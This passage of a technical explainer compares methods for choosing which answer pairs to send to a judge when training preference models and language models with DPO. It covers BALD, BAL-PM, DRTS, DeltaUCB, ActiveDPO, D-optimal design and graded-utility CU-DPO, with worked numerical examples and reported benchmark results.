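| A against D | 93% | 0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Least-certain selection takes the pair whose average prediction is closest to 50%, which is A against B. This works well with a consistent judge, because a prediction near 50% then means the model hasn't learned the answer. Here the uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning the labels themselves vary, and distinguishing A's true share of 52.5% from 50% would take about 1,600 labels at two standard errors.

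BALD, the mutual information between a label and the preference model's weights, is highest for B against E. A label on that pair helps the preference model score an unfamiliar kind of solution. Selecting pairs by BALD wastes labels when that knowledge is useless for training the small model. If the small model writes an equation once in a thousand samples, learning E's score will barely affect its training. A garbled answer can also look just as informative as E.

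A rule that favors pairs with a large expected quality gap picks A against D. The label gives the preference model no new information, since every posterior sample already gives A a 93% chance of being preferred. It is meant to show the language model a clear contrast between a good and a bad solution, but in mathematics an answer checker would supply the same label for free.

### Why a batch repeats itself

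Judges usually label pairs in batches, but the scores in the table are correct only for the next label. If the pool contains fifty pairs like A against E, all fifty have high BALD scores and enter the batch together. With the linear head described earlier and a prior variance of 1, the first label on such a pair cuts the variance of the equation feature from 1 to 0.8. The fiftieth cuts it from 0.0755 to 0.0741, a reduction less than a hundredth as large. Scoring whole batches jointly would avoid this redundancy, but a batch of 64 pairs has $2^{64}$ possible sets of verdicts, and even approximations that build the batch one pair at a time take a lot of computation.

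Melo and colleagues proposed a cheaper correction in 2024, the Bayesian Active Learner for Preference Modeling (BAL-PM). It adds a bonus for prompts that differ from those already chosen. The language model turns each prompt into a vector of $m$ features, and the priority of a pair with prompt $x$ is

$$\text{BALD} + \alpha\Big(\log \ell(x) - \frac{\psi(n(x)+1)}{m}\Big).$$

Here $\ell(x)$ is the distance from the prompt to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among all prompts, labelled or not, so prompts in sparse regions get a larger bonus. The number of already chosen prompts within that distance is $n(x)$, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. The first chosen neighbour lowers the priority by $\alpha/m$, the second by a further $\alpha/(2m)$ and the third by a further $\alpha/(3m)$. The bonus comes from an estimate of the entropy of the chosen prompts, which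 is high when they are spread widely over the feature space.

BAL-PM computes the BALD scores once per batch. It takes the pair with the highest priority, raises the counts of nearby prompts and repeats until the batch is full. These updates take little compute because the distances between prompts never change.

Melo and colleagues tested the method on 92,858 human-labeled pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The preference model was an ensemble of small networks on a frozen 7-billion-parameter language model. BAL-PM matched the quality of random choice with 33% fewer labels on new Reddit posts and 68% fewer on news articles, which the training pool did not contain. BALD alone did no better than random choice on the Reddit posts. Only about 70% of the prompts in a BALD batch were distinct, whereas BAL-PM's batches contained almost no repeats until it began to run out of new prompts.

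The pool had only about 14,000 distinct prompts, with six to seven pairs each, which made repetition unusually easy. Sending the judge one pair per prompt removes the most obvious repeats without any entropy term, so the saving could be smaller there. Melo and colleagues measured quality by how much probability the preference model gave to held-out labels, and did not train a language model on the chosen pairs. They warn that the bonus could favour nonsensical prompts if these lie far apart in the feature space.

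### Searching for wide quality gaps

*ActiveUltraFeedback*, from ETH Zurich, chooses one pair of answers per prompt and tests the chosen pairs on both reward models and language models. It follows the active learning loop with 64 prompts at a time, but collects one answer per prompt from each of 30 open-weight language models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. It trains only the preference model between rounds, on a sample of the labels collected so far.

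The uncertainty comes from an ensemble like the one in *RewardUQ*, with 20 small heads on the frozen 4-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. Each answer's range is its mean score plus or minus $\beta$ standard deviations, where $\beta$ is 1 or 2 (unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO).

*ActiveUltraFeedback* introduces two rules that look for a wide gap. Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS) works as follows:

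1. Draw a random score for each answer, uniformly from its range, and take the answer with the highest draw.
2. Draw new scores for all the answers and take the one with the lowest.
3. If both draws lead to the same answer, repeat the second draw. After a set number of failures, choose the partner at random.

On the baker's problem with $\beta = 1$, E's range is −0.5 to 2.5. E has the highest draw 30% of the time and A has it otherwise, while D always has the lowest. DRTS therefore asks the judge to compare A with D in 70% of cases and E with D in the rest, so it explores a little while keeping the contrast within each pair wide.

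DeltaUCB (from "upper confidence bound") selects pairs without random draws. For every ordered pair, it subtracts the bottom of the second answer's range from the top of the first answer's range, then picks the pair with the largest difference. In the table, this is E against D, with a difference of 3.5. Because each answer has its own range, the rule can also waste labels on near-duplicates, as described earlier.

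The paper compares these rules with several others. InfoMax picks the pair with the widest range of win probabilities. Double Thompson Sampling (DTS) makes two separate draws and takes the best answer in each, so it compares likely winners. MaxMin has the judge rate all 30 answers and keeps the best and the worst. DeltaQwen pairs the answer of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with that of a 0.6-billion-parameter one and treats the larger model's answer as the winner, without using a judge. It is based on Geng and colleagues' (2025) delta learning hypothesis that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than the quality of either answer.

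The judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, rated answers from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The researchers used each method's pairs to train a language model with DPO and a new reward model, both starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT. The table shows results on the roughly 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Gains are in percentage points over the starting model, and the four-benchmark average includes GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

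| Method | Rating of winner and loser | Gain on GSM8K | Average gain on four benchmarks | Reward model's gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 and 3.56 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 and 3.16 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DTS | 4.86 and 4.58 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMin | 4.93 and 1.61 | 2.2 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.55 and 2.92 | 5.5 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| DRTS | 4.75 and 1.97 | 5.5 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
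| DeltaUCB | 4.71 and 2.11 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

The gap in quality between the winner and the loser matters more for DPO than the quality of the winner. DTS found better winners than DRTS did, but its losers were nearly as good as its winners, so the language model learned little from the pairs. InfoMax mostly chose answers from small, older models, whose erratic quality made them hard to predict.

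### How far the one-sixth claim goes

The claim of equal or better results from as little as one-sixth of the data applies to the language models. DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB beat DPO on 60,000 pairs chosen at random or by the older uncertainty rules. Reward models improved more slowly and needed about 40,000 pairs to match the original UltraFeedback dataset.

AlpacaEval 2 contributes a large part of the average gain, but on the other three benchmarks DRTS still gained 8.3 points on average, compared with 3.6 for random choice. The average advantage over random choice also held on three other sets of 80,000, 140,000 and 272,000 prompts. It was less consistent in mathematics. On the largest set, the Tulu 3 prompts, random pairs improved GSM8K by 5.5 points, DRTS by 5.0 and DeltaUCB by 2.8.

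Repeated runs gave weaker results than the headline figures. Over five random seeds, DRTS gained an average of 11.4 points and DeltaUCB 10.1, still far above random choice. But on RewardBench 2, the two rules averaged 27.7 and 28.2 points, about the same as the single random run. The researchers also tuned the selection settings on the benchmarks they report, which probably inflates the headline results.

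The label count excludes the 26 million preference pairs used to train the frozen reward model. It also excludes the computation needed to generate 30 answers per prompt, whereas random choice needs only two. The paper puts generating and judging all the answers at 600 GPU hours each, and the active learning loop at another 32. From these figures, 10,000 selected pairs would take about 112 GPU hours and 60,000 random pairs about 80, so with this model as the judge, selection would use more computation than it saves. If people judged the pairs at 30 cents each, needing 50,000 fewer labels would save at least $15,000, and the extra computation would cost little by comparison.

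Sampling from only one small model will probably also produce narrower gaps than sampling from a pool that includes models of up to 671 billion parameters.

### Why the two models need different pairs

DeltaQwen gave the best DPO results and the worst reward model, while InfoMax did well on RewardBench 2 and badly with DPO. Part of the reason is that a preference model and a language model start with different knowledge. Let $p$ be the true chance that the first answer wins and $\hat p$ the chance that the implicit rewards predict. Since DPO weights each verdict by $\beta$ times the predicted chance of the opposite one, the average push towards the first answer is

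$$p\,\beta(1-\hat p) - (1-p)\,\beta\hat p = \beta(p - \hat p).$$

At the start of DPO, $\hat p$ is 50% for every pair. The average push is then $0.43\beta$ for A against D and $0.025\beta$ for A against B, about 17 times weaker. Verdicts on the close pair mostly cancel out because they favor A and B almost equally often. The push for A against D also lasts, because with $\beta = 0.1$ it would vanish only once training had changed the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by a factor of $e^{26}$, or about 200 billion.

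The same formula applies to the preference model, without the factor $\beta$. That model already predicts 93% for A against D, so the average update from that pair is zero. It learns more from B against E, and it needs varied training pairs because it must later judge many kinds of pairs. DeltaQwen's winners all come from a larger model and its losers from a smaller one, so a reward model could learn to recognise the larger model's style without learning much about quality.

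If the preference model already predicts with high confidence that A beats D, it could label the pair itself. DeltaQwen's success suggests that DPO sometimes needs no judge for such pairs. But the result depends on the training method. With SimPO, a method related to DPO that needs no reference model, DeltaQwen's average gain was 14.5 points, compared with 16.6 for random pairs and 18.1 for DRTS. With IPO, another related method, the gains were 9.8, 12.3 and 15.8 points, respectively.

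In mathematics, an answer checker can supply pairs that differ widely in quality, so the paid judge is better used to compare correct solutions whose order the preference model cannot yet predict.

### What theory says about close pairs

A pair may not need a label if its winner is already clear, even when the size of the score gap is uncertain. For example, the winner is clear when the estimated gap is 5 with a margin of error of 2, but either answer could be better when the gap is 0.5 with a margin of 1. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, build a theory on this observation. They aim to predict the more popular answer correctly for every pair in a fixed pool, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

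They describe each pair by a feature vector $z$ that changes sign when the answers swap places, and they assume that the true score gap is exactly $z^\top\theta^*$ for some unknown weights $\theta^*$. No pair may be an exact tie, and the judge must give a fresh, independent verdict each time the same pair comes up. Let $q_z$ be the share of labels spent on pair $z$ and $p_z$ its true win probability. The difficulty of a pool is then

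$$\rho^* = \min_{q}\max_{z}\frac{z^\top H_q^{-1} z}{(z^\top\theta^*)^2}, \qquad H_q = \sum_z q_z\, p_z(1-p_z)\, z z^\top.$$

The numerator measures how uncertain the gap of pair $z$ remains under a given division of the labels. G-optimal design, a standard method, is based only on this uncertainty. Dividing by the squared gap shifts labels towards pairs whose winner is harder to determine.

Zhao and Jun give an algorithm for which the number of labels needed has one term that grows with $\rho^*$ and some further terms. They prove that, under the Bradley-Terry model, no method with the same guarantee can improve on the $\rho^*$ term by more than a constant factor, ignoring logarithmic factors. The constant depends on the largest true gap in the pool, and is about 3 when that gap is 3 and about 51 when it is 6.

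The guarantee requires far too many labels to use directly. With 2,048 features, the formula gives more than five billion labels for the warm-up phase alone. Running the algorithm also requires knowing in advance how small $p_z(1-p_z)$ can get. At the end, the algorithm collects a second set of labels on the pairs it has already chosen, because the proof doesn't hold if the final fit uses labels gathered adaptively.

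The practical version is a greedy rule that picks the pair with the largest value of

$$\text{margin of error} - |\text{estimated gap}|.$$

On the baker's problem, with a margin of one standard deviation, this gives 1.0 for B against E, 0.9 for A against E and −2.6 for A against D, so the greedy rule agrees with BALD here. Zhao and Jun analyse an idealised pool of $d$ unrelated pairs, where one pair has a gap of $\epsilon$ and the rest have a gap of 1. They prove that a rule based on the margin alone needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels, while the greedy rule needs on the order of $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 labels for the margin rule and 200 for the greedy rule, ignoring constants and logarithms.

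The greedy rule was tested on human labels for helpful and harmless dialogue, using a linear head on a frozen Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. Averaged over 50 runs, reward models trained on the pairs it selected predicted held-out labels more accurately than those trained on pairs chosen at random or by four other rules. With least-certain selection, accuracy improved slowly at first but eventually came close to the greedy rule's. The greedy rule's reward models also chose somewhat better answers from sets of eight, as scored by two larger reward models, though some differences were within the margin of error.

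The theory's goal gives every pair equal weight, which limits its use for alignment. A method that must get every winner right has to keep collecting comparisons of A and B until it is clear which is slightly more popular, even though DPO gains almost nothing from the answer. Zhao and Jun leave open how a more accurate reward model affects the language model trained with it.

### Selection when preferences form a cycle

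Some of these rules search for the best answer, which may not exist under the general preference model (GPM). If A beats E, E beats B and B beats A, there is no best answer for DTS to find, and no best or worst answer for DRTS. Both rules also need a score for each answer, which the GPM doesn't provide.

Rules that use only pair probabilities or pair scores carry over more easily. Least-certain selection and BALD need no change. InfoMax and DeltaUCB need a range for each pair score, which an ensemble of GPM heads can supply directly. DRTS needs a substitute, such as drawing one head at random and taking the pair with the largest score under that head. This keeps the random exploration and the preference for wide gaps without ranking the answers, but it is derived from the formulas and has not been tested.

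The width of the range can determine whether a rule leads to the discovery of a cycle. In the earlier example, many labels on A against E and E against B left three possibilities for A against B. The four equally likely combinations of angles give that pair scores of 0.866, 0, 0 and −0.866, so its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 0.61. The two labelled pairs each have a known score of 0.866. With $\beta = 1$, DeltaUCB gives A against B an upper limit of 0.61, which is below 0.866, so it does not select the pair. Raising $\beta$ to 2 increases the limit to 1.22 and ranks the pair first. BALD also ranks it first, because the expected information from a label is 0.06 bits for A against B and zero for either of the other pairs.

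The theory of Zhao and Jun can also cover cycles, since the goal is to identify the winner of each pair rather than a best answer. The scores $\phi_i^\top\Theta\,\phi_j$ from the earlier model with fixed answer features are linear in the entries of $\Theta$ and change sign when the answers swap places, as the theory requires. The proof does not cover a GPM that learns its own vectors, because its scores are not linear in the weights.

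A large score gap between two answers is a poor guide for choosing DPO pairs when the answers are part of a cycle. If the judge labels all three pairs among A, E and B, each solution wins once and loses once, and the three updates cancel exactly at the start of training. For DPO, a developer using the GPM should therefore choose pairs by the gap between the answers' average scores against all candidates. These averages are equal in a symmetrical cycle, so the developer would skip the pairs among A, E and B and instead pair one of them with C or D. BALD can still select pairs inside the cycle when the aim is to improve the preference model.

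## Selecting pairs with the model being trained

A language model trained with DPO already contains a preference model, because its implicit rewards predict which of two answers the judge will prefer. A developer can rank pairs with those predictions instead of using a second model, and can choose which pairs to label based on what the language model still has to learn. The risk is that when the predictions are wrong, the ranking can leave out the pairs whose labels would correct them.

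### Two methods from 2024

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) selects pairs in two steps. The first step keeps prompts on which the model's answers have high entropy, meaning that its probability is spread over many different answers. The second keeps the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, where the model is most confident about which answer is better. These pairs are chosen because DPO changes the model most when a confident prediction turns out to be wrong.

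The second step therefore works only while the model makes confident errors. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) found that the method did well on Gemma-2B but worse than random choice on Llama-2-7B. Lin, Verma and colleagues suggest that the model often ranks pairs with large gaps wrongly early in training but mostly correctly later, when labelling them changes little.

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, treat confident predictions in the opposite way. Their method sends a pair to the judge only if the model's certainty about it falls below a threshold. It labels the other pairs with the model's own predictions, called pseudo-labels, and trains on those too. Ji and colleagues also prove that, for a related reinforcement learning algorithm, the number of queries grows at most like $m^2/\Delta^2$, ignoring logarithms, where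 $m$ is the number of features and $\Delta$ is the gap in reward between the best answer and the next best. With 2,048 features and a gap of 0.5, this bound is about 17 million labels, so it doesn't help a developer with a budget of a few thousand.

### Choosing labels by experimental design

D-optimal design, a standard statistical method for choosing which measurements to take when each one costs money, has become particularly popular for preference labels, according to Zhao and Jun. *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Kveton, Li and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to DPO.

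They treat the language model as if training changed only its last layer. The log-probability of an answer is then $\theta^\top z$ minus a normalising term, where $z$ holds the answer's last-layer features. For two answers with feature difference $d = z_1 - z_2$, the gap in implicit reward becomes

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y_1) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_2) = \beta\,(\theta^\top d - b), \qquad b = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

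Since $b$ is a known number, DPO turns into ordinary logistic regression on $d$. The information in the labels gathered so far adds up to the matrix

$$V = \gamma I + \beta^2 \sum_n p_n(1-p_n)\, d_n d_n^\top,$$

where $p_n$ is the predicted chance that the first answer wins comparison $n$, and the small constant $\gamma$ makes $V$ invertible from the start. Apart from the factor $\beta^2$, this is the matrix $H$ of the Laplace approximation, built here from the features of the model in training.

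D-optimal design looks for the labels that make the determinant of $V$ as large as possible, because the volume of the region in which the true weights plausibly lie shrinks as the determinant grows. Adding one pair multiplies the determinant by $1 + \beta^2 p(1-p)\, d^\top V^{-1} d$. The best next pair is therefore the one with the largest value of

$$\beta^2\, p(1-p)\; d^\top V^{-1} d.$$

When the remaining uncertainty is small, this score is proportional to BALD, so the two rules will mostly agree.

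Before training, every $p$ is 50%, so the weight in front is the same for all pairs and the rule picks the pair with the largest $d^\top V^{-1} d$. Unlike a rule based on reward gaps, it can therefore choose the first pairs. Suppose again that the solutions to the baker's problem have one feature for being short and one for using an equation, and that $V$ starts as the identity matrix.

| Feature difference $d$ | Score at the start | Score after a label on the first pair |
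|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| (0, 0.8) | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The first label doubles the top left entry of $V$, which halves the remaining uncertainty about shortness. The second pair loses almost as much of its score as the first, because it tests nearly the same contrast. The third pair tests the unexplored feature, so it now ranks first.

The example divides out the common weight of $\beta^2/4$, so its identity matrix corresponds to $\gamma = \beta^2/4$, or 0.0025 when $\beta$ is 0.1. If $\gamma$ were 1 instead, each label would add only 0.0025 to $V$, and the rule would request about 225 labels like the first before reaching the third pair.

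$V$ also changes as soon as the rule picks a pair, before the judge has answered, so the developer can fill a whole batch without collecting near-duplicates. BALD needed an extra correction to do this. Each update of the inverse takes a number of multiplications proportional to the square of the number of features. Kveton and colleagues save further time by refitting the weights only after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on labels, and by scoring only 256 random candidates at each step.

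The linear model is a rough approximation. A language model multiplies the probabilities of many tokens to get the probability of an answer, and DPO usually changes every layer or an adapter inside the layers, so the features shift during training. Kveton and colleagues prove that, if the linear model is right and the pool is diverse enough, then with $n$ labels and $m$ features the largest error in any pair's log-odds shrinks like $m/\sqrt{n}$, ignoring logarithms and constants. With 2,048 features and 5,000 labels, that expression is 29, far larger than any realistic log-odds.

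The method has two versions, ADPO and ADPO+. ADPO (unrelated to Ji and colleagues' rule of the same name) collects labels as it selects pairs. ADPO+ assumes that labels for the whole pool already exist and uses them to estimate the probabilities before it picks a subset. On image data converted into preferences, where the linear model holds, ADPO+ needed fewer than 8,192 labels to match the lowest maximum error that random selection reached with 32,768. ADPO came second on this measure. But ADPO+ only saves training time, since someone has already paid for all the labels.

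The results on language models were less clear. Kveton and colleagues tested Llama-3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Phi-3 on 5,000 prompts from the preference dataset Nectar. ADPO was among the best three of five methods at larger budgets, but accuracy showed no consistent pattern. They think many of the paired answers were too similar in quality to tell apart. They measured how well the trained models predicted preferences and did not test the answers those models generate.

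### Gradients through the whole model

ActiveDPO, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, drops the assumption that only the last layer matters. In the linear model, $\beta z$ is the gradient of the implicit reward, meaning its rate of change with respect to each weight. Lin and colleagues use the gradient with respect to the model's actual weights instead. For each pair they compute

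$$g = \nabla_\theta \hat r_\theta(x,y_1) - \nabla_\theta \hat r_\theta(x,y_2), \qquad \text{score} = \sqrt{g^\top V^{-1} g},$$

where $V$ now adds up $g g^\top$ over the pairs chosen so far. The formula has no factor $p(1-p)$, so it does not depend directly on how confident the model is.

The justification is a bound on the error of the predicted reward gap:

$$\big|\text{predicted gap} - \text{true gap}\big| \le \nu \sqrt{g^\top V^{-1} g} + \varepsilon.$$

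The factor $\nu$ is the same for every pair, and $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the network gets wider, so a high score means that the model's estimate of the pair's gap might be far off. The proof requires a very wide, fully connected network, a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model, and a training penalty that the experiments left out. It does not cover transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Lin and colleagues say that extending it to them would require a proof that a trained transformer behaves like a Gaussian process as its width grows, and they cite experiments that make this plausible.

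The exact calculation is also impossible in practice, because $g$ has one entry per weight. Lin and colleagues therefore take gradients only for a LoRA adapter, which has 1 to 2% as many weights as the model, and multiply them by a random matrix to compress them to 8,192 numbers. This roughly preserves the products between vectors that the score depends on. Performance fell with fewer than 8,192 numbers and did not improve with more.

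They also rescale every gradient to length one and give two contradictory reasons for this. In one passage they argue that longer texts produce smaller gradients, so the unscaled rule would favour short answers, and in another they argue the reverse. The second seems more likely for DPO, which adds up log-probabilities over tokens instead of averaging them. Rescaling helped on long answers to questions and made little difference on summaries.

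The experiments used Gemma-2B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-2-7B to summarise Reddit posts and answer questions at length. In each round the model wrote three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, for 3,000 candidate pairs, and the rule picked 50 of them. Lin and colleagues report that ActiveDPO led to higher average rewards than random choice, the method of Muldrew and colleagues, and an earlier design-based rule. In one setting, however, the methods ended with similar rewards.

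The same reward model labelled the pairs and graded the final answers, so a method that exploited that model's quirks would score well here but might do worse with human judges. The size of the gain is also hard to state because the paper shows results only in charts, based on 100 prompts per task. Lin and colleagues observe that selection methods differ less on larger models. This would be encouraging for work on small models, but the three models come from different families, so size is not the only possible explanation.

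Another experiment supports using the model being trained to choose its own pairs. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two different sets of texts, then trained both models on each of three sets of preference pairs. One set of pairs gave one model its best win rate and the other its worst. Two models and three sets of pairs are a small sample, but a selection rule that ignores the model being trained would have to select the same pairs for both.

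### Weighing both possible labels

*Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF* (Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) bases its selection rule on the size of the DPO update. If the model gives the first answer a chance $p$ of winning, the update has size $\beta(1-p)G$ when that answer wins and $\beta p\,G$ when it loses, where $G$ is the length of the difference between the two answers' log-probability gradients. The rule divides the average of the two sizes by their standard deviation. This is the Sharpe ratio, which in finance compares an investment's expected return with its risk. The rule is meant to find pairs that produce a large update whichever answer the judge prefers.

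One version, SHARP, treats the two verdicts as equally likely, and another, W-SHARP, uses the model's own $p$. In both, $G$ appears above and below the fraction line and cancels, so the developer never has to compute a gradient. The paper's formulas simplify to

$$\text{SHARP} = \frac{1}{|2p-1|}, \qquad \text{W-SHARP} = \frac{2\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{|2p-1|}.$$

At $p = 60\%$ the values are 5.0 and 4.9, and at 90% they are 1.25 and 0.75. Both formulas depend only on $p$ and grow as it approaches 50%, so they rank pairs in the same order as least-certain selection. The cancellation that makes the rule quick to compute also removes the size of the update from the rule. A comparison of A with B, which is a matter of taste, would again rank near the top. Before the first update every $p$ is 50%, and the formulas divide by zero for every pair.

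Belakaria and colleagues tested the rule with GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B on two sets of human preferences. At each step, they labelled 64 of 384 candidate pairs and made one DPO update, up to 28,672 labels in total. GPT-4o then compared the models' answers with the datasets' preferred answers, in both orders. Both versions of the rule beat ordinary DPO with the same number of labels, by up to 5% in win rate, and performed about equally well. The researchers conclude that the model's own prediction adds little as a prior, but a simpler explanation is that the two versions are algebraically bound to choose the same pairs from the same model. The results are evidence that least-certain selection can help DPO, but they don't show an advantage over other selection rules, because ordinary DPO was the only baseline.

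### Designing for the quality of the final model

D-optimal design reduces uncertainty in every direction of the feature space, including directions that matter only for answers the model hardly ever writes. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* derives a rule from the goal of alignment itself, which is high reward with a KL penalty. Let $q$ describe how the labels are divided among the candidate pairs. The paper proves that, with enough labels, the final model falls short of the best possible one by at most a constant times

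$$\frac{1}{n}\operatorname{tr}\big(F\,\Sigma_q^{-1}\big), \qquad \Sigma_q = \sum_{\text{pairs}} q_{\text{pair}}\; g\,g^\top,$$

where the trace, tr, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. $F$ is the Fisher information of the language model, which measures how strongly a small change of the weights in each direction alters the probabilities of its answers. $\Sigma_q$ measures how well the chosen comparisons pin down each direction. A lower bound of the same form shows that no way of training on those comparisons can do better on average, apart from a constant factor.

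For example, suppose there are only two kinds of pair, with differences (1, 0) for shortness and (0, 0.8) for the use of an equation. The model rarely writes equations, so let the diagonal entries of $F$ be 1 and 0.01. If a share $q$ of the labels goes to the first kind, the trace is

$$\frac{1}{q} + \frac{0.01}{0.64\,(1-q)},$$

which is smallest at $q = 8/9$. D-optimal design would split the labels evenly, and the even split needs about 60% more labels to reach the same bound. The design thus avoids a weakness that D-optimal design shares with BALD.

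The ideal division depends on the best possible model, which nobody knows in advance, so the developer computes both matrices at the reference model. The guarantee weakens as the distance between the two models grows. The developer also fixes the design before the judge gives any verdict. That suits developers who send all their pairs to annotators at once, but earlier verdicts can't affect which pairs are chosen later.

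In simulations that matched the theory, designs computed at the reference model came close to the ideal ones and did better than uniform sampling. Sampling the answers most likely under the reference model did badly, so giving weight to $F$ is not the same as comparing the most likely answers.

The evidence from language models is more limited. With GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) and 175 labels on film reviews, the design gave a better trade-off than the baseline between the reward, positive sentiment, and distance from the reference model. The baseline took the first 175 comparisons in one test and two arbitrary answers per prompt in the other. With Pythia-2.8B on helpful and harmless dialogue, GPT-4.1 chose answers from the model trained with the design more often than the baseline's at three sampling temperatures. The two budgets shown for that test were 80,400 and 96,480 labels,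 half or more of the pool. The comparison was with arbitrary pairs, so the gain over D-optimal design or ActiveDPO on a real language model is unknown.

### Compute and memory for a small model

The table gives the resource requirements for a model with 2 billion parameters and 2,048 last-layer features, assuming that each stored number takes four bytes and that the design for final quality also uses last-layer features.

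| Rule | Passes per candidate answer | Numbers stored per answer | Matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gap or Sharpe ratio | Forward, with and without training | 2 | None |
| D-optimal design, last layer | Forward, with and without training | About 2,050 | 17 MB |
| Design for final quality | Forward, reference model only | About 2,050 | Two of 17 MB |
| ActiveDPO | Forward and backward | 8,192 | 268 MB |

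The first two rules use the probability of each answer under both the current model and the reference model. Training with a LoRA adapter avoids the need for a second copy of the weights, because switching the adapter off restores the reference model.

ActiveDPO compresses gradients with a random projection to reduce the storage they need. A full gradient for one answer takes 8 gigabytes, and a LoRA gradient takes 80 to 160 megabytes. The LoRA gradients for the 3,000 answers of one round would fill 240 to 480 gigabytes, but only 98 megabytes after projection. The random projection matrix would have at least 164 billion entries, so a program has to generate it piece by piece.

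Computing time is modest by comparison. At the settings of Lin and colleagues, ActiveDPO computes 60 gradients for every label it requests, or 300,000 for a budget of 5,000 labels. If each answer has 300 tokens, this takes about three hours on a processor that sustains 100 trillion operations per second. Generating the answers and retraining the model after each round take additional time. All this computing costs little compared with 5,000 human labels, which cost at least $1,500 at 30 cents each. An automatic judge at one cent per label would cost only $50, so a developer might do better to label more pairs chosen at random.

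### When the model is overconfident

Implicit rewards can become overconfident in the same way as the classifiers that Guo and colleagues studied. This can harm selection because an overconfident model also underestimates how much it could learn from a label.

The three pairs from the earlier example show how large the effect can be. Suppose the pool contains many pairs with the difference (1, 0), whose predictions stay near 50% because the choice is a matter of taste, and one pair with the difference (0, 0.8). The true chance for this last pair is also 50%, but the model may be wrongly sure of the outcome. With the factor $p(1-p)$ included and scaled to equal 1 at even odds, the rule of Kveton and colleagues behaves as follows.

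| Predicted chance for the pair (0, 0.8) | Its score | Labels on other pairs before its turn |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.41 | 2 |
| 95% | 0.12 | 8 |
| 99% | 0.03 | 39 |

The delay would be sensible if the 95% were right, but when it is wrong, the judge labels eight other pairs before correcting the error. A temperature of 2.15, the value fitted in the calibration example, would reduce the 95% to 80% and nearly remove the delay.

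The Sharpe ratio would put this pair at the bottom of the ranking at any temperature. The method of Muldrew and colleagues would do better here because it selects pairs with large gaps first, so the pair would go to the judge early if the prompt passed the entropy step.

Pseudo-labels add the same error to the training data. In the highest bin of the calibration example, the model gave its favourites an average 95% chance of winning, but they won only 75% of the time. With a threshold of 90%, a quarter of the pseudo-labels would be wrong, five times as many as the model predicts. Real verdicts on those pairs would on average push the model by $\beta(0.75 - 0.95) = -0.2\beta$, which lowers its confidence. A pseudo-label always marks the favourite as the winner, so it pushes the model by $\beta(1 - 0.95) = 0.05\beta$ and makes it even more confident.

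Rules without the factor $p(1-p)$ avoid this feedback. The plain score $d^\top V^{-1} d$ depends on which pairs the judge was trained on, not on the predicted winner, and the same is true of ActiveDPO's score for any fixed set of weights. However, these rules also select unfamiliar pairs whose winner really is obvious.

Like BALD with a Bradley-Terry model, methods that select pairs with the model being trained can still miss a cycle, such as people preferring A to E, E to B and B to A. The implicit reward also gives each answer a single score, so many labels comparing A with E and E with B would make the preference between A and B look settled.

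A developer can limit the damage by using the unweighted score in the first rounds and calibrating the implicit rewards on the random check set from the calibration section. Including the factor $p(1-p)$ is safer once a temperature has been fitted on that set. Pseudo-labels are worth using only if, among random pairs above the threshold, the predicted winner is preferred about as often as the model predicts. Checking this takes many random pairs because few will fall above the threshold. In the example, only 20 of 200 did.

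## Training with graded utilities in place of win-or-lose labels

A preference label records that solution A beat solution D, but not by how much. A judge can supply that information by giving each solution a score between 0 and 1. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) introduces CU-DPO, a method that trains on such scores, called utilities. CU-DPO selects pairs by utility rather than uncertainty. The judge scores every solution before pairs are selected, so selection reduces training time but not the number of solutions the judge must score. Graded scores still matter for active learning because they could change both the cost of a label and what DPO learns from it.

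### Scores, repairs and pairs

Mohsin and colleagues took 450 problems from three mathematics collections and built their training data in five steps:

1. A language model solves each problem eight times, each time with a different strategy prompt. The strategies are direct calculation, step-by-step reasoning, working backwards, an alternative method, repeated verification, algebra, numerical work and conceptual explanation.
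2. A judge model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, scores each of the 3,600 solutions on correctness, efficiency and coherence. It also chooses the weights that combine the three scores into a utility.
3. The language model tries to repair every solution with a utility below 0.4, in up to five rounds. The prompt asks it to fix the errors and keep the strategy, without giving it the score or the correct answer. A repaired solution stays in the data only if its utility rose.
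4. The first training phase teaches the choice of strategy. It pairs the best original solution to each problem with each of the other seven, which gives 3,150 pairs.
5. The second phase teaches how to carry a strategy out. It uses 2,680 pairs, described as two solutions that follow the same strategy, usually an original and its repaired version.

The scores for the baker's problem might look like this (the values are invented, the weights are 1.8, 0.6 and 0.6, and the weighted sum is divided by three).

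| Solution | Correctness | Efficiency | Coherence | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
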